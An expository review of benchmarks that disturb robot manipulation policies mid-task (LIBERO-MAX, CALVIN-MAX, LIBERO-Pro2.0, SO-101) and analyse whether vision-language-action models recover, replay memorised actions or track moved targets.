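A handover puts a robot in an unfamiliar state by changing who controls it. Moving an object while the robot is reaching for it can do the same, because undisturbed runs rarely produce the resulting combination of arm and object positions. Two simulation benchmarks from late 2026 test current robot policies with such changes, most of them vision-language-action models that learned from demonstrations.

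*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the earlier benchmark, introduced pairs of matched runs in which only one run is disturbed partway through the task. Both runs have the same task, starting state and random seed. The first continues undisturbed. The second repeats the first run's actions until the gripper comes within 18 cm of the relevant object, and then the simulator makes a single change that lasts for the rest of the episode. It may move the object to be grasped or that object's destination, put an obstacle in the way, shift the camera, add noise to the images, change the lighting, recolour the scene or add five irrelevant objects.

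Zhang and colleagues ran 8,000 such pairs on each of fourteen policies. Every policy succeeded less often after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The size of the drop can mislead, because a policy that rarely succeeds cannot drop far. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but it completed only 26.1 per cent of tasks without a change, and it failed 56.1 per cent of those same tasks when the change was added. MolmoAct2 dropped 13.4 points but failed only 20.8 per cent of the tasks it had completed without a change. Moving the object to be grasped was the most harmful change for eleven of the fourteen policies, while new lighting made little difference to most.

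Observing more often did not prevent the loss of success after a change. On 800 of the pairs, Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four of the policies executed between observations, and the change lowered success by 11.1 to 23.0 points at every setting. X-VLA's success after a change rose from 10.8 per cent with an observation every two actions to 39.2 per cent with one every sixteen. Its undisturbed success rose as well, from 21.9 to 60.4 per cent, so the improvement is mostly the familiar benefit of action chunks.

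Comparing a run in which the world changes with one in which it doesn't shows whether the change hurt performance, but not whether the interruption was the cause, since a moved object may be in a harder place. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) describes this problem in a test where objects jumped during an attempt. After jumps of 5 cm, two vision-language-action models succeeded in 17 and 4 of 45 attempts. After jumps of 10 cm, they succeeded in 5 and 0. But the jumps took the objects outside the positions the models had trained on, so the models might have failed even if the objects had been there from the start.

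For camera shifts only, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by also shifting the camera before the robot's first action. X-VLA succeeded 68.2 per cent of the time with the original camera, 12.4 per cent when the camera shifted mid-task and 1.3 per cent when it shifted at the start. But an early shift alters everything the robot does afterwards, so those runs share no history with the others.

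### A third run

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) solves this with a third run that does share the history. The benchmark builds on CALVIN, a simulated table with blocks, a drawer and a sliding door, where a policy carries out five instructions in a row. Each instruction is limited to 360 steps, and the chain ends at the first failure. A change affects one instruction in the chain, and all three runs are identical until that instruction begins.

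In the no-change run, the policy runs undisturbed. In the early-change run, the change is already in place when the instruction begins. In the mid-change run, it happens while the arm is moving, usually when the gripper first comes within 6 cm of the object, which tends to be about halfway through the instruction. The change is the same in the early-change and mid-change runs, so a block that moves ends up in the same new place.

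Let B, E and M be the success rates in the no-change, early-change and mid-change runs. The total effect of the change is M − B. Subtracting E and adding it back gives

M − B = (E − B) + (M − E)

E − B is the cost of the changed world, which the policy pays even when it meets that world from the start. M − E is the effect of timing. For X-VLA under a camera shift, B is 82.8 per cent, E is 49.4 and M is 63.8, so

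−19.0 = −33.4 + 14.4

Performance drops by about 33 points when the camera is shifted from the start, but by only 19 when it shifts mid-motion. An experimenter who ran only the no-change and mid-change tests would see the 19-point loss and might wrongly blame the interruption.

The effect of timing combines several factors. By the time the scene changes, the policy has already done part of the work, which helps if that work is still useful. But it also has fewer steps left, and it may have queued actions or memories based on the old scene.

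A delay can therefore hurt an agent even when its feedback is perfect. Suppose the agent on the number line reads the target's position and steps towards it, with a limit of ten steps. If the target is at −4 from the start, the agent arrives on step four. If the target moves from 10 to −4 after step five, the agent has to turn back from 5 and would not arrive until step fourteen, after the limit. If the target moves from 10 to 14 instead, and the limit is long enough, the agent arrives on step fourteen whether the move came early or late.

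Using three runs also makes it possible to distinguish kinds of agent that would look the same with only two. An agent that replays memorised moves misses a relocated object in both changed runs, so its timing effect is zero and its success rate is much lower than in the unchanged world. An agent like MT3, which looks once and then replays, can reach the object if it moved early but not if it moved late, so its timing effect is strongly negative. An agent that keeps looking can succeed in both changed runs. A timing effect near zero could therefore come from an agent that never uses the object's position or from one that uses it throughout, and the success rate in the changed world shows which is more likely.

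### Ten policies on held-out cases

Pakdamansavoji used 672 cases to form hypotheses, then finalized the hypotheses and analysis code before testing each of ten released policies on 1,526 other cases. The record of this is internal, not a public registration. Of the 1,526 cases, 1,377 use the same eight kinds of change as the earlier benchmark, and 149 disturb the robot itself. The table gives the percentage of affected instructions that each policy completed in the 1,377 cases.

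| Policy | No change | Early change | Mid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 92.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Seer-Large | 85.1 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| X-VLA | 81.8 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| MoDE | 79.3 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| UniVLA | 71.5 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| GR-1 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 57.2 | 45.2 | 47.5 |
| RoboFlamingo | 51.4 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.1 |
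| Average | 69.9 | 60.5 | 63.0 |

Every policy lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points when the change came mid-motion, and lost more when it was there from the start.

The average combines kinds of change that had different effects. Camera shifts, image noise, new lighting, new colours and extra objects are perceptual changes, which alter what the policy sees but not where it has to go. They reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were present from the start, and the estimated difference was in the same direction for all ten policies. Image noise and extra objects accounted for most of the difference.

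Physical changes move the object or its destination, block the path or disturb the robot. For these changes, the timing effect was −0.6 points (95 per cent interval −2.2 to +0.9). Pakdamansavoji rightly reports this as no detectable effect, because the interval includes zero but also a drop of about two points.

The physical changes matter more for recovery because they alter the state but not the robot's sensing. When the object to be grasped moved, the timing effect ranged only from −2.3 points for one policy to +1.7 for others. Policies that plan a whole movement when the instruction begins, without using later observations, should do much worse when a block moves late than when it moves early. The near-zero timing effect therefore counts against the idea that these policies work that way.

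A push on the arm is the closest counterpart to the push on the number line. The simulator moved the gripper, along with any block it was holding, 5 or 10 cm horizontally. This lowered success by 4.2 points on average, or 5.6 in the cases where the push took effect. The timing of the push again had no detectable effect. The policies still completed most of their instructions, which looks like good recovery.

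How much of the recovery is due to the policies depends on what they command. If a policy commands movements relative to the arm's current position, a replay would carry the 5 or 10 cm error to the end. If it commands absolute positions, the arm's own controller will pull the gripper back to the planned route even during a replay, just as the joint controllers did for the walking robots. The ten policies include both kinds, and the average combines their results.

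Pushes were also difficult to score because success in CALVIN is determined by comparing the scene with a record from the start of the instruction. An experimenter who moves something can therefore complete or undo a task by accident. In an early version of the analysis, FLOWER appeared to lose 63 points when the push came while it was carrying a block. After Pakdamansavoji corrected the record for whatever the push had moved, the loss was 1 point.

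### Changes that never happened

In many cases the planned change never happened, because the policy had already failed an earlier instruction, the gripper never came close enough to the object to trigger the change, or the simulator had no valid place to put a moved block. Pakdamansavoji keeps these cases in the success rates and gives them the same outcome in all three runs. This prevents a policy from looking better because its hardest cases dropped out, but it makes the measured losses smaller than they were in the cases where the change happened.

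The change took place in only 45 to 81 per cent of each policy's 1,377 cases, depending on the policy. The other cases add nothing to the headline loss, so dividing that loss by the share of cases with a change gives the loss in those cases. FLOWER and RoboFlamingo have almost the same headline loss, 4.6 and 4.4 points, but the change took place in 80.5 per cent of FLOWER's cases and 55.3 per cent of RoboFlamingo's. In the cases with a change, FLOWER therefore lost 5.7 points and RoboFlamingo lost 8.0.

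The comparison of timing effects avoids this dilution by using only cases where the change happened, but this creates a selection problem. The change happened in 73.6 per cent of the perceptual cases and only 52.1 per cent of the physical ones. The remaining physical cases are those where the simulator found room for the change, and they may not be typical.

These results don't support ranking the policies. The perceptual and physical timing effects differed by 6.0 points across the ten policies, but the difference was statistically clear for only four of them individually. Three copies of MoDE that differed only in their training seed varied by 3 to 4 points, about half the size of the perceptual effect, so Pakdamansavoji treats the result as a property of the group. The result also comes from a single simulator, in which a block jumps instantly to its new place, whereas on a real table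 the policy might see it move.

### Discarding the plan and rewinding the arm

Corrupted images do less harm when they arrive late, perhaps because the policy is still executing actions it planned from clean images, or perhaps because it has less left to do. Pakdamansavoji used two more runs on the perceptual cases to distinguish these explanations. In the flushed run, the policy discards its queued actions when the change arrives and has to plan again from the changed images. In the rewound run, the arm and the policy's memory are also returned to where they were when the instruction began, while the world stays changed.

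X-VLA executes 20 actions before it processes a new image. Its success rate was 6.2 points higher in the ordinary mid-change run than in the rewound run, and just discarding the queued actions removed 4.7 of those points. It coped with the corrupted images largely because it was still executing actions chosen before the corruption. Open-loop execution also helped the walking robots whose oscillators ignored a failed sensor, so success after a perceptual change can't be taken as evidence of feedback.

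Other policies benefited mainly from their progress. FLOWER did 5.7 points better than its rewound run, and only 1.5 points came from the queue. Four of the policies replan at every step and have no queue to discard, but they still did 4.0 to 8.1 points better than their rewound runs.

All ten policies did worse after rewinding, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. Rewinding removes the progress made before the change, but it also leaves the policy less time, so the drop alone does not confirm that the earlier progress is what helps. If the change comes at step 50, the rewound policy has 310 steps to carry out the whole instruction, while the early-change run has all 360. The median shortfall ranged from 28 to 66 steps across the policies.

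The largest effect, 3D Diffuser Actor's 20.4 points, comes more from the time limit than from the images. The mid-change run scored about 8 points higher than the early-change run, which scored about 12 points higher than the rewound run. When Pakdamansavoji limited the early-change run to the same number of steps as the rewound run, the 12-point gap shrank to about 1 point. The time limit was always tight for this policy, whose published score came from runs that allowed 1,200 steps per instruction.

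Unequal time also complicates Pakdamansavoji's preset test of whether the rewound run matched the early-change run to within 3 points. Only three policies passed. With the time equalised, every gap except UniVLA's was within 1.8 points of zero. That check was done afterwards, so it explains the failures, but they still count as failures.

Discarding the queued actions recovered little of the success lost to physical changes. In 130 of the original 672 cases, physical changes lowered FLOWER's success from 97.7 to 89.2 per cent, and emptying the queue at exactly the right moment recovered 2.3 of those 8.5 points. The interval for this gain runs from −2.3 to +7.1 points, so emptying the queue may have no benefit or may recover most of the loss. FLOWER executes only ten actions between observations, which leaves few outdated actions to discard.

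### Where the gripper goes when the block has moved

Success rates can't show what a policy did when it failed, so Pakdamansavoji tracked the gripper's path after the simulator moved the block the gripper was about to grasp. The ten policies had 613 such runs in total, of which 463 succeeded and 150 failed.

If the failures were replays, the gripper should have continued to where the block used to be. When the block moved, the gripper was typically about 6 cm away and moving closer. Pakdamansavoji counted a run as reaching the old place if the gripper came within 3 cm of it at any point afterwards. The gripper did so in only 27 of the 150 failures (18 per cent). It also did so in 61 of the 463 successes (13 per cent), so some policies passed close to the old place and still finished the task.

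This is the most direct evidence against replay in either benchmark. A policy that had stopped using its observations would have reached the old location in nearly every run, but these policies did so in only about one run in seven. At most a small minority of the failures could be replays of the original grasp. Brief replays are still possible because several policies finish a queue of planned actions before taking a new observation.

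The gripper also turned towards the block's new place, usually within a few steps. A turn counted if the gripper moved more towards the new place than towards the old one for five steps in a row. The median delay was zero to six steps for nine of the policies and 16 steps for 3D Diffuser Actor. The gripper turned at some point in all 613 runs, including every run that failed.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a policy can meet the criterion without reacting if the new place happens to lie ahead of the gripper. Two policies had a median delay of zero, which suggests that this happened often. Comparing these runs with the matching no-change runs would show which of the turns were real reactions.

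In 34 of the 150 other failures, the policy completed a different task from the one in the instruction. In the remaining 116, it kept moving but didn't finish. None of the policies froze, unlike the Amidar agent on its altered boards.

The results are less favourable when the destination moves. In 395 runs, the simulator moved the target block while the policy was carrying another block to stack on it. The gripper reached the target's old position in 18 of 122 failures (15 per cent) and 11 of 273 successes (4 per cent). Going to the old position was associated with failure here, but it did not happen in most failures. In another 41 runs, the policy completed a different task.

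Pakdamansavoji also changed the instruction while the arm was moving, to a different task in the same scene. In 230 runs across the ten policies, success was 9.4 points lower than when the policies had the new instruction from the start. Only 4 of the 38 failed runs completed the old task, so continuing with the original instruction again explains little of the drop. The experiment was small and exploratory, and no single policy showed a clear effect.

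### Responding without recovering

The failed runs with a moved block show why it helps to score responses and recoveries separately. One policy might reach for the block's new position and fumble the grasp, while another closes its gripper at the old position. An experimenter who records only success would put both in the same category.

A response can be in the right direction but too small. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, measured this in policies that predict future images as well as actions. They moved the target and recorded how far the policy's predicted grasp moved in the same direction:

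gain = shift in predicted grasp ÷ distance the target moved

A gain of 1 means the grasp follows the target completely, and a gain of 0 means it doesn't follow. The model ImageWAM had an average gain of 0.885 at the start of a movement and 0.063 after 48 actions. If the target moved 10 cm, the predicted grasp would shift by nearly 9 cm at the start but by less than 1 cm after 48 actions.

Park and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations. Each begins with the arm in roughly the same position and the target in any of many places, so the arm's starting position is unrelated to where the target is. Later in the movement, the arm's position predicts the target's position well, because in every demonstration the arm was heading there. The demonstrations never include a case where the arm has nearly reached one place while the target is in another, so the policy has no examples of the correction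 it needs.

The weak response also lowered success. In a task with two bottles, both models succeeded every time when the target stayed where it was, but moving it after 24 actions reduced success to 66.7 per cent for one model and 72.9 per cent for the other.

These findings don't contradict the gripper paths in CALVIN-MAX, which judges whether a gripper turned towards the new place only by its direction of movement over five steps. A gripper that set off the right way and stopped short would still count. The training data may also matter, because CALVIN's data come from people playing freely with the objects on the table, which probably produces more varied combinations of arm and object positions than demonstrations that all start alike.

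Even a correct response of adequate size may not lead to recovery. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tested target-following robot policies by rotating the robot until the target left its view. When the target slid out of view gradually, one policy, OmTrackVLA, turned back the right way in 76 per cent of cases but found the target again in only 30 per cent. Giving the policies the direction of the rotation helped all of them find the target, so they were able to make the movements needed to recover but didn't make them reliably.

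A change may still affect a policy after the policy recovers. In CALVIN-MAX, most changes stay in place for the rest of the chain. Among cases where a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next instruction after the change. The average completion rate for that next instruction was 85.5 per cent without a change. It was 78.0 per cent when the change came early and about the same, 77.5 per cent, when it came mid-motion. The policies seem to have difficulty with the changed world again on each new instruction.

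A policy can also accurately follow the movement of the wrong object. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), π0.5 adjusted its reach when the experimenters shifted the target by 10 cm. But in all nine tests that combined a shift with swapping the positions of two objects, the policy followed the object in the target's usual position, even though the instruction named the other one.

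## Robots cut off from new images after a disruption

Some policies behave as though they aren't using their camera. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. One task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air where it usually stood. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the arm still went for the salad dressing.

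Similarly, when an object was moved, the arm headed for the place where it had stood in the demonstrations. Two of the three policies never succeeded once the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units. LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, so a policy could score over 90 per cent from memory. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on memorised action sequences and scene layouts.

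That goes further than the evidence, because the researchers made all these changes before the arm moved, and the results don't show how the policies respond to a disturbance during the movement. A policy that recognised the scene and used the arm's measured position to steer to a remembered spot would also grasp at the air, but unlike a policy replaying fixed movements, it would return to its course after a push. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger follow-up partly by the same researchers, describes the same behaviour but warns that this alone does not establish memorisation as the cause.

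### Changes that a replay survives

The follow-up tested 17 policies on eight tasks, with 20 kinds of change during execution. Success rates fell by 26.5 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 16.7 points for LingBot-VA to 32.5 for OpenVLA-OFT. These averages are weak evidence about recovery, because they combine changes as different as a jolt to the arm, a dropped object, dimmer lighting and a reworded instruction.

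One of the follow-up's experiments helps to sort them. The researchers tried several ways of helping five of the policies after a change, including replaying the actions from an undisturbed reference run. Replay lowered average success by 16.8 to 40.8 points compared with letting the policy carry on, but it is useful as an open-loop control. The table gives percentage success for π0.5 and for Cosmos Policy, a world-action model (one that learns to predict future images as well as actions).

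| Change during the task | π0.5 carries on | π0.5 replay | Cosmos carries on | Cosmos replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 94.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Target briefly hidden | 92.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 |
| Camera moves | 16.3 | 98.8 | 75.8 | 99.4 |
| Gripper held open on first grasp | 87.6 | 1.9 | 87.4 | 1.9 |
| Arm joints displaced | 78.3 | 11.9 | 93.3 | 9.4 |
| Held object dropped elsewhere | 65.3 | 0.0 | 32.5 | 0.6 |
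| Target moves | 50.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Destination moves | 76.9 | 7.5 | 26.9 | 5.6 |
| Destination occupied | 19.8 | 18.1 | 21.4 | 20.6 |
| Path blocked | 21.1 | 16.9 | 9.0 | 15.0 |

For nine of the 20 kinds of change, the replays succeeded 89 to 100 per cent of the time for every policy except OpenVLA-OFT. These changes affect the images, the instruction, the timing or irrelevant objects, so the original actions still work as well as before. A policy that succeeds after one of them has resisted a distraction rather than recovered from a disruption. When the camera moved, π0.5 did far worse than its own replay because it was using the images, which had become misleading.

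The other eleven kinds of disruption do require a correction. Averaged over these, the five policies succeeded 51 to 68 per cent of the time and their replays 3 to 10 per cent. This is good evidence of feedback, and the clearest cases are the displaced arm and the failed first grasp. In the failed grasp, the simulator holds the gripper open during the first attempt to close it on the object. A replay lifts the empty gripper and carries on, while the policies usually go back and try again.

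The last two rows of the table are the closest in this benchmark to William James's test of going round a wall. Something either occupies the destination or blocks the arm's path while leaving another route clear. Both policies did about as well as a replay, as did two of the other three. These policies can return to a target when the usual movement still works, but the results give little sign that they look for another way when it doesn't.

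LingBot-VA, another world-action model, did not have this weakness and finished 92.5 per cent of tasks with an obstacle in its path. It had the best average of all 17 policies, but finished only about 1 per cent of tasks after an object was dropped.

Training can also teach a robot to go around an obstacle. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 demonstrations that included changes of this sort and 800 ordinary ones. They then tested it on tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data, with obstacles that were either present from the start or appeared midway. Its success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent, but the fine-tuning had already included examples of going around obstacles.

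### Live images against an old one

A replay removes the policy's feedback altogether. To find out how much the new images contribute, the researchers left the policy in control and changed only what it saw. With live images, it saw the scene as it was. With frozen images, it kept receiving the last image from before the change. They ran both versions with and without the change and calculated

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

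where S is the success rate, 1 marks runs with the change and 0 marks runs without it. The first bracket is the benefit of live images after a disruption, and the second is their benefit in ordinary operation. A calculation of this form is called a difference-in-differences. The subtraction is necessary because freezing a robot's images may do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

Take OpenVLA-OFT when the target moves. In undisturbed runs, it succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time with live images and 45.6 per cent with frozen ones, a benefit of 51.5 points. After the target moved, it succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time with live images and never with frozen ones, a benefit of 5.4 points. So

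G = (5.4 − 0.0) − (97.1 − 45.6) = −46.1

After the move, the policy succeeded only with live images, so its score of −46.1 doesn't show that it ignored the new images or that they did harm. Its success rate with frozen images was already zero, which made −46.1 the highest score it could have got given the other three rates. The researchers also explain that a negative score means new images helped less than usual, not that they didn't help. As a proportion, new images mattered more after the move, because freezing them removed all of the policy's success there and only about half of it otherwise.

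The 51.5-point figure is also questionable. OpenVLA-OFT scored about 48 per cent in most undisturbed runs with frozen images. It scored 48.8 per cent after most changes when the robot paused, and again when it replayed a reference run after a change that affected only the images. Such different treatments should not all halve the success rate. The policy may have failed about half the time in these follow-up runs for an unrelated reason, such as a difference in the set-up. If its true undisturbed rate in these runs was 48.8 per cent instead of 97.1, the score for the moved target would be about +2.

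The average scores of the five policies run from −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT to −4.1 for π0.5. These scores are compatible with the policies using feedback, partly because the freeze is short. It starts just before the change and lasts for an eighth of the steps that an undisturbed run normally takes. Then the live images return, and the policy can make its correction late. When the simulator held the gripper open on the first grasp, Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.4 per cent of the time with live images and 90.6 per cent with frozen ones. Its replay succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, so the policy was certainly correcting something, but it didn't need new images straight away.

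π0.5 had the largest positive score, +40.7, after a dropped object. It succeeded 65.3 per cent of the time with live images and 19.4 per cent with frozen ones, a gap of 45.9 points, compared with only 5.2 points in undisturbed runs. This would be strong evidence that π0.5 detects the loss of the object and changes what it does, if the drop were equally hard in every experiment. But when the researchers combined the drop with a reworded instruction, which is harmless by itself, π0.5 succeeded only 17.5 per cent of the time with live images. The drop may therefore have been harder in some experiments than in others, which may account for part of the score.

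The strangest results came from blocked paths, where four of the five policies did better when they couldn't see the obstacle at first. Cosmos Policy went from 9.0 per cent with live images to 50.0 per cent with frozen ones, and π0.5 went from 21.1 to 41.3. Seeing an unfamiliar object may disturb a policy more than the object obstructs the arm. That can't be the whole explanation, because a replay uses no images of the obstacle and did no better than 17 per cent for any policy. Freezing the images may also change the arm's timing, so that it arrives after a temporary obstacle has gone.

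### Looking more often, pausing and resetting

Taking new images more often did not consistently raise the success rate, although it should have if old images were the main problem. The researchers kept the length of each predicted action chunk fixed and varied how much of it the robot executed before taking a new image. They tested five changes that require a new plan, namely a moved target, a moved destination, an occupied destination, a blocked path and a dropped object. Average success was 21.6 per cent when the robots executed whole chunks, 24.1 per cent with half chunks and 19.2 per cent with an eighth of a chunk.

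The policies in this average showed opposite trends. Cosmos Policy and FastWAM, also a world-action model, did better with frequent images, while Anchor-Align, a policy trained for robustness, did better with long stretches of action between images. An eighth of a chunk is also one action for OpenVLA-OFT but four for FastWAM. The research on action chunks found that frequent images can lower success even when nobody disturbs the robot. Because these averages include only disturbed runs, they can't be used to separate the effect of a slower reaction to the change from the ordinary effect of image frequency.

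Pausing the robot after the change raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for every policy except OpenVLA-OFT, which fell by 15.7. The gains are suspiciously large. After the target moved, Anchor-Align succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time if it carried on and 89.4 per cent if it paused, close to its undisturbed rate of 91.3. But in separate tests where the target was in a new place from the start, it succeeded only 39.6 per cent of the time. The displacements in the two tests may have differed, but a pause shouldn't make a moved object easier to reach than if it had been there from the start. More likely, the target was back in its usual place, or had not yet moved, when the robot resumed. If so, the experiment shows the value of waiting until a disruption is over.

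The effect of returning the arm to its position before the change is easier to interpret. On average, it made little difference to four policies (between −0.4 and +2.5 points), but OpenVLA-OFT lost 31.6 points. It helped most when the disruption had moved the arm. For example, after the joints were displaced, resetting the arm raised π0.5 from 78.3 to 96.3 per cent. It made almost no difference to π0.5 when the target had moved (50.4 per cent without a reset and 49.4 with one), because the disruption hadn't changed the arm's position.

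### Errors that nobody caused

On a real robot, most errors come from the policy and the hardware rather than from an experimenter. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) measured how often policies recover from these errors. The SO-101 is a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors and play in its joints, so it often makes mistakes. Yu and Qiu fine-tuned each of four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials on each of four tasks, such as packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder.

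The recovery rate is the share of failures after which the policy returns to a valid state and resumes progress without human help. π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 failures (30.8 per cent), Wall-X from 8 of 39 (20.5 per cent), ACT from 2 of 31 (6.5 per cent) and SmolVLA from 1 of 31 (3.2 per cent). ACT was trained only by imitating the task demonstrations, while the others were also pretrained on images and language.

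The counts are small and depend on which events are included. ACT failed all 20 trials of a colour-sorting task, but Yu and Qiu recorded only seven opportunities to recover in them. Recovery also varied by task, with π0.5 recovering from 6 of 12 failures when packing snacks and from none of 8 when sorting colours. The difference between π0.5 and ACT is probably real, but the four policies can't be ranked precisely.

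In LIBERO-Pro2.0, π0.5 succeeded in 73.8 per cent of runs with a change, far above its 30.8 per cent on the real SO-101 arm, but the two figures have different denominators. The simulated figure includes every run with a change, even if the change was harmless or the planned actions still worked. For the real arm, Yu and Qiu count only events in which something had already gone wrong. They also accept a return to useful progress as a recovery, whereas a simulated run counts as a success only if the task is finished. The real arm's rate is therefore lower despite a looser definition of success.

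The failed grasps are a fairer comparison. In simulation, π0.5 still finished 87.6 per cent of tasks after the simulator held its gripper open. The policy had made no mistake in those trials, so the object was in reach, the arm was in the right place, and nothing interfered with the second attempt. When a real arm misses an object, the cause is often still there, such as a poor estimate of the object's position or a motor that stops short, and repeating the same movement produces the same miss. Yu and Qiu found repeated movements without progress in 91 per cent of π0.5's failed trials. Recovery rates after imposed disruptions can therefore greatly overstate how well a policy recovers from its own errors.

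### Recovery supplied from outside the policy

Since policies recover unreliably, several groups have built systems that monitor a policy and intervene when something goes wrong, without changing its weights. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CoRe, which intervenes when the policy's internal activations differ too much from those in successful runs. CoRe feeds the policy artificial images to work out what it would have done from a recent moment when things were still normal, while the real arm stays still. The imagined movement stops just before the arm would touch anything. CoRe then moves the real arm to that point, puts back any displaced objects that matter, and returns control to the policy.

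On a real arm, CoRe raised π0.5's successes from 9 to 17 out of 20 after a jolt to the joints, and from 4 to 19 out of 20 after a rearrangement of the objects. In simulated LIBERO tasks, average success after a physical disruption rose from 43.5 to 88.2 per cent. In those simulated runs, though, the software reset the objects' positions, so the arm didn't have to put them back. When the researchers allowed for how often the arm could have grasped each object, the success rate fell to 81.9 per cent.

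B2FF, the method in *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), relies more on the policy. It requires a policy that predicts an image of the near future and then chooses actions to bring it about. Before the robot moves, the policy generates a series of these images from the undisturbed scene. After a disruption, a separately trained selector picks one as the goal. The policy then acts towards that goal from its current camera image, instead of predicting a new future from an unfamiliar scene.

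On simulated tasks with a shifted gripper, a shifted object or an object knocked over, the policy succeeded 56.3 per cent of the time by itself and 74.0 per cent with B2FF. To get the higher figure, the experimenters told B2FF when the disruption had happened. When B2FF had to detect the disruption from the robot's own movements, success was 64.4 per cent. More than half of the 17.7-point gain therefore depended on information that a robot in use wouldn't have.

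In both cases the combined system recovers because it senses a deviation and acts to correct it, but the policy's role differs. CoRe returns a displaced object to where the policy expects it, so the policy continues from a familiar state. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the policy could have reached the object in its new place. With B2FF, the policy makes the corrective movements itself, based on what it currently sees. It could already make these movements, but without help it often aimed at the wrong intermediate goal.

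As with the walking robots and their joint controllers, a control test can show which layer made the correction. Here the test is to give the policy alone the same disruption. Its successes show how well it recovers by itself, and only the additional successes should be credited to the combination. With CoRe, π0.5 succeeded 17 and 19 times out of 20, compared with 9 and 4 times alone. A robot's maker may care only about the combined totals, but they would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the network learned.

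## Finding out which target an agent returns to

When a policy makes its own corrections, a push shows that it is correcting but not which target it is returning to. Suppose an object and a flag both stood at 10 on the number line in every training episode. One agent walks to the object, another to the flag, and a third to position 10, which it has memorised. All three recover from every push, so we can't tell them apart using pushes alone.

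A disruption helps to identify an agent's target only if the agent would move differently afterwards depending on which target it has. Suppose an agent on a line steps towards its target 90 per cent of the time and away from it 10 per cent of the time, and the target is either position 10 or position 14. After a push to 2, eight rightward steps are equally likely with either target, so they do not help to distinguish the two. After a push to 12, two leftward steps have a probability of 0.81 if the target is 10 and 0.01 if it is 14. If the two targets seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 81 to 1 in favour of 10.

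Current robot policies have this ambiguity too. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object before the robot moved, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six vision-language-action models closed it almost only where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

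Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place. To find out which, the researchers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. Three policies still went to the place the scene's original task required. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 instead went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, although it was now somewhere else.

π0.5 could also find objects by sight. The researchers blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction influences the actions inside the network. By a stricter count, the intact policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route from words to actions raised it to 64. With the object in its usual place, blocking the direct route hardly mattered, and the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.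 The remembered place and the visible object had been the same place until someone moved the object.

### Moving the object during the episode

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) moved objects before and during an episode. They trained simulated robot arms with contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no reward. One network learns to estimate how likely each future state is to follow from an action, and the policy learns to choose actions that raise the probability of a given goal state, such as a peg in its hole or a lid on its box.

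The researchers moved the object by up to 5 cm along each of three axes, either at the start or partway through the episode (at step 50 for the peg and step 20 for the lid). They compared agents trained only on the one hard goal with agents that had also trained on easier goals. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't give exact figures. The single-goal agents did better than the others in three of the four combinations of task and timing, and the paper describes them as robust to moves at the start and somewhat robust to moves during the episode.

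The goal state stayed the same, so the test shows whether the arm can find a displaced peg but not whether it would follow a displaced hole. Some of the moves were probably too small to require a correction, and the comparison has no replay to show how many. Liu and colleagues think the single-goal agents did well because they had explored a wide range of states in training, which would make many of the displaced positions familiar.

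*HyperSim* (2026) reports success rates for a similar test on a real robot, in which a person abruptly changed the state of the target object while the policy π0 was running. The policy succeeded 60 per cent of the time when its training data included simulated disturbances of this kind and 25 per cent when it didn't. If a policy grasps an object that has moved further than the gripper can tolerate, it can't be relying only on a memorised location, however it was trained.

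Failures can also help identify an agent's target. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze a goal it could not reach, the agent seemed to head for the goal and then got stuck. It scored nothing, but where it got stuck suggested where it was trying to go.

### Changing the goal the agent is given

If the agent receives its goal as an input, an experimenter can change the goal directly. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) did this in XLand, DeepMind's collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds. At every step, the agent receives a first-person view and a statement of its goal, such as being near a purple sphere. It never receives the reward as an input, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has met the goal.

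The researchers took 500 tasks with simple one-part goals and changed the goal partway through each episode, which had never happened in training. They extended episodes from the normal 900 steps to 1,350, so the agent pursued the first goal for 450 steps and then had a full 900 for the second. They counted only the agent's score after the change, and any other players stood still.

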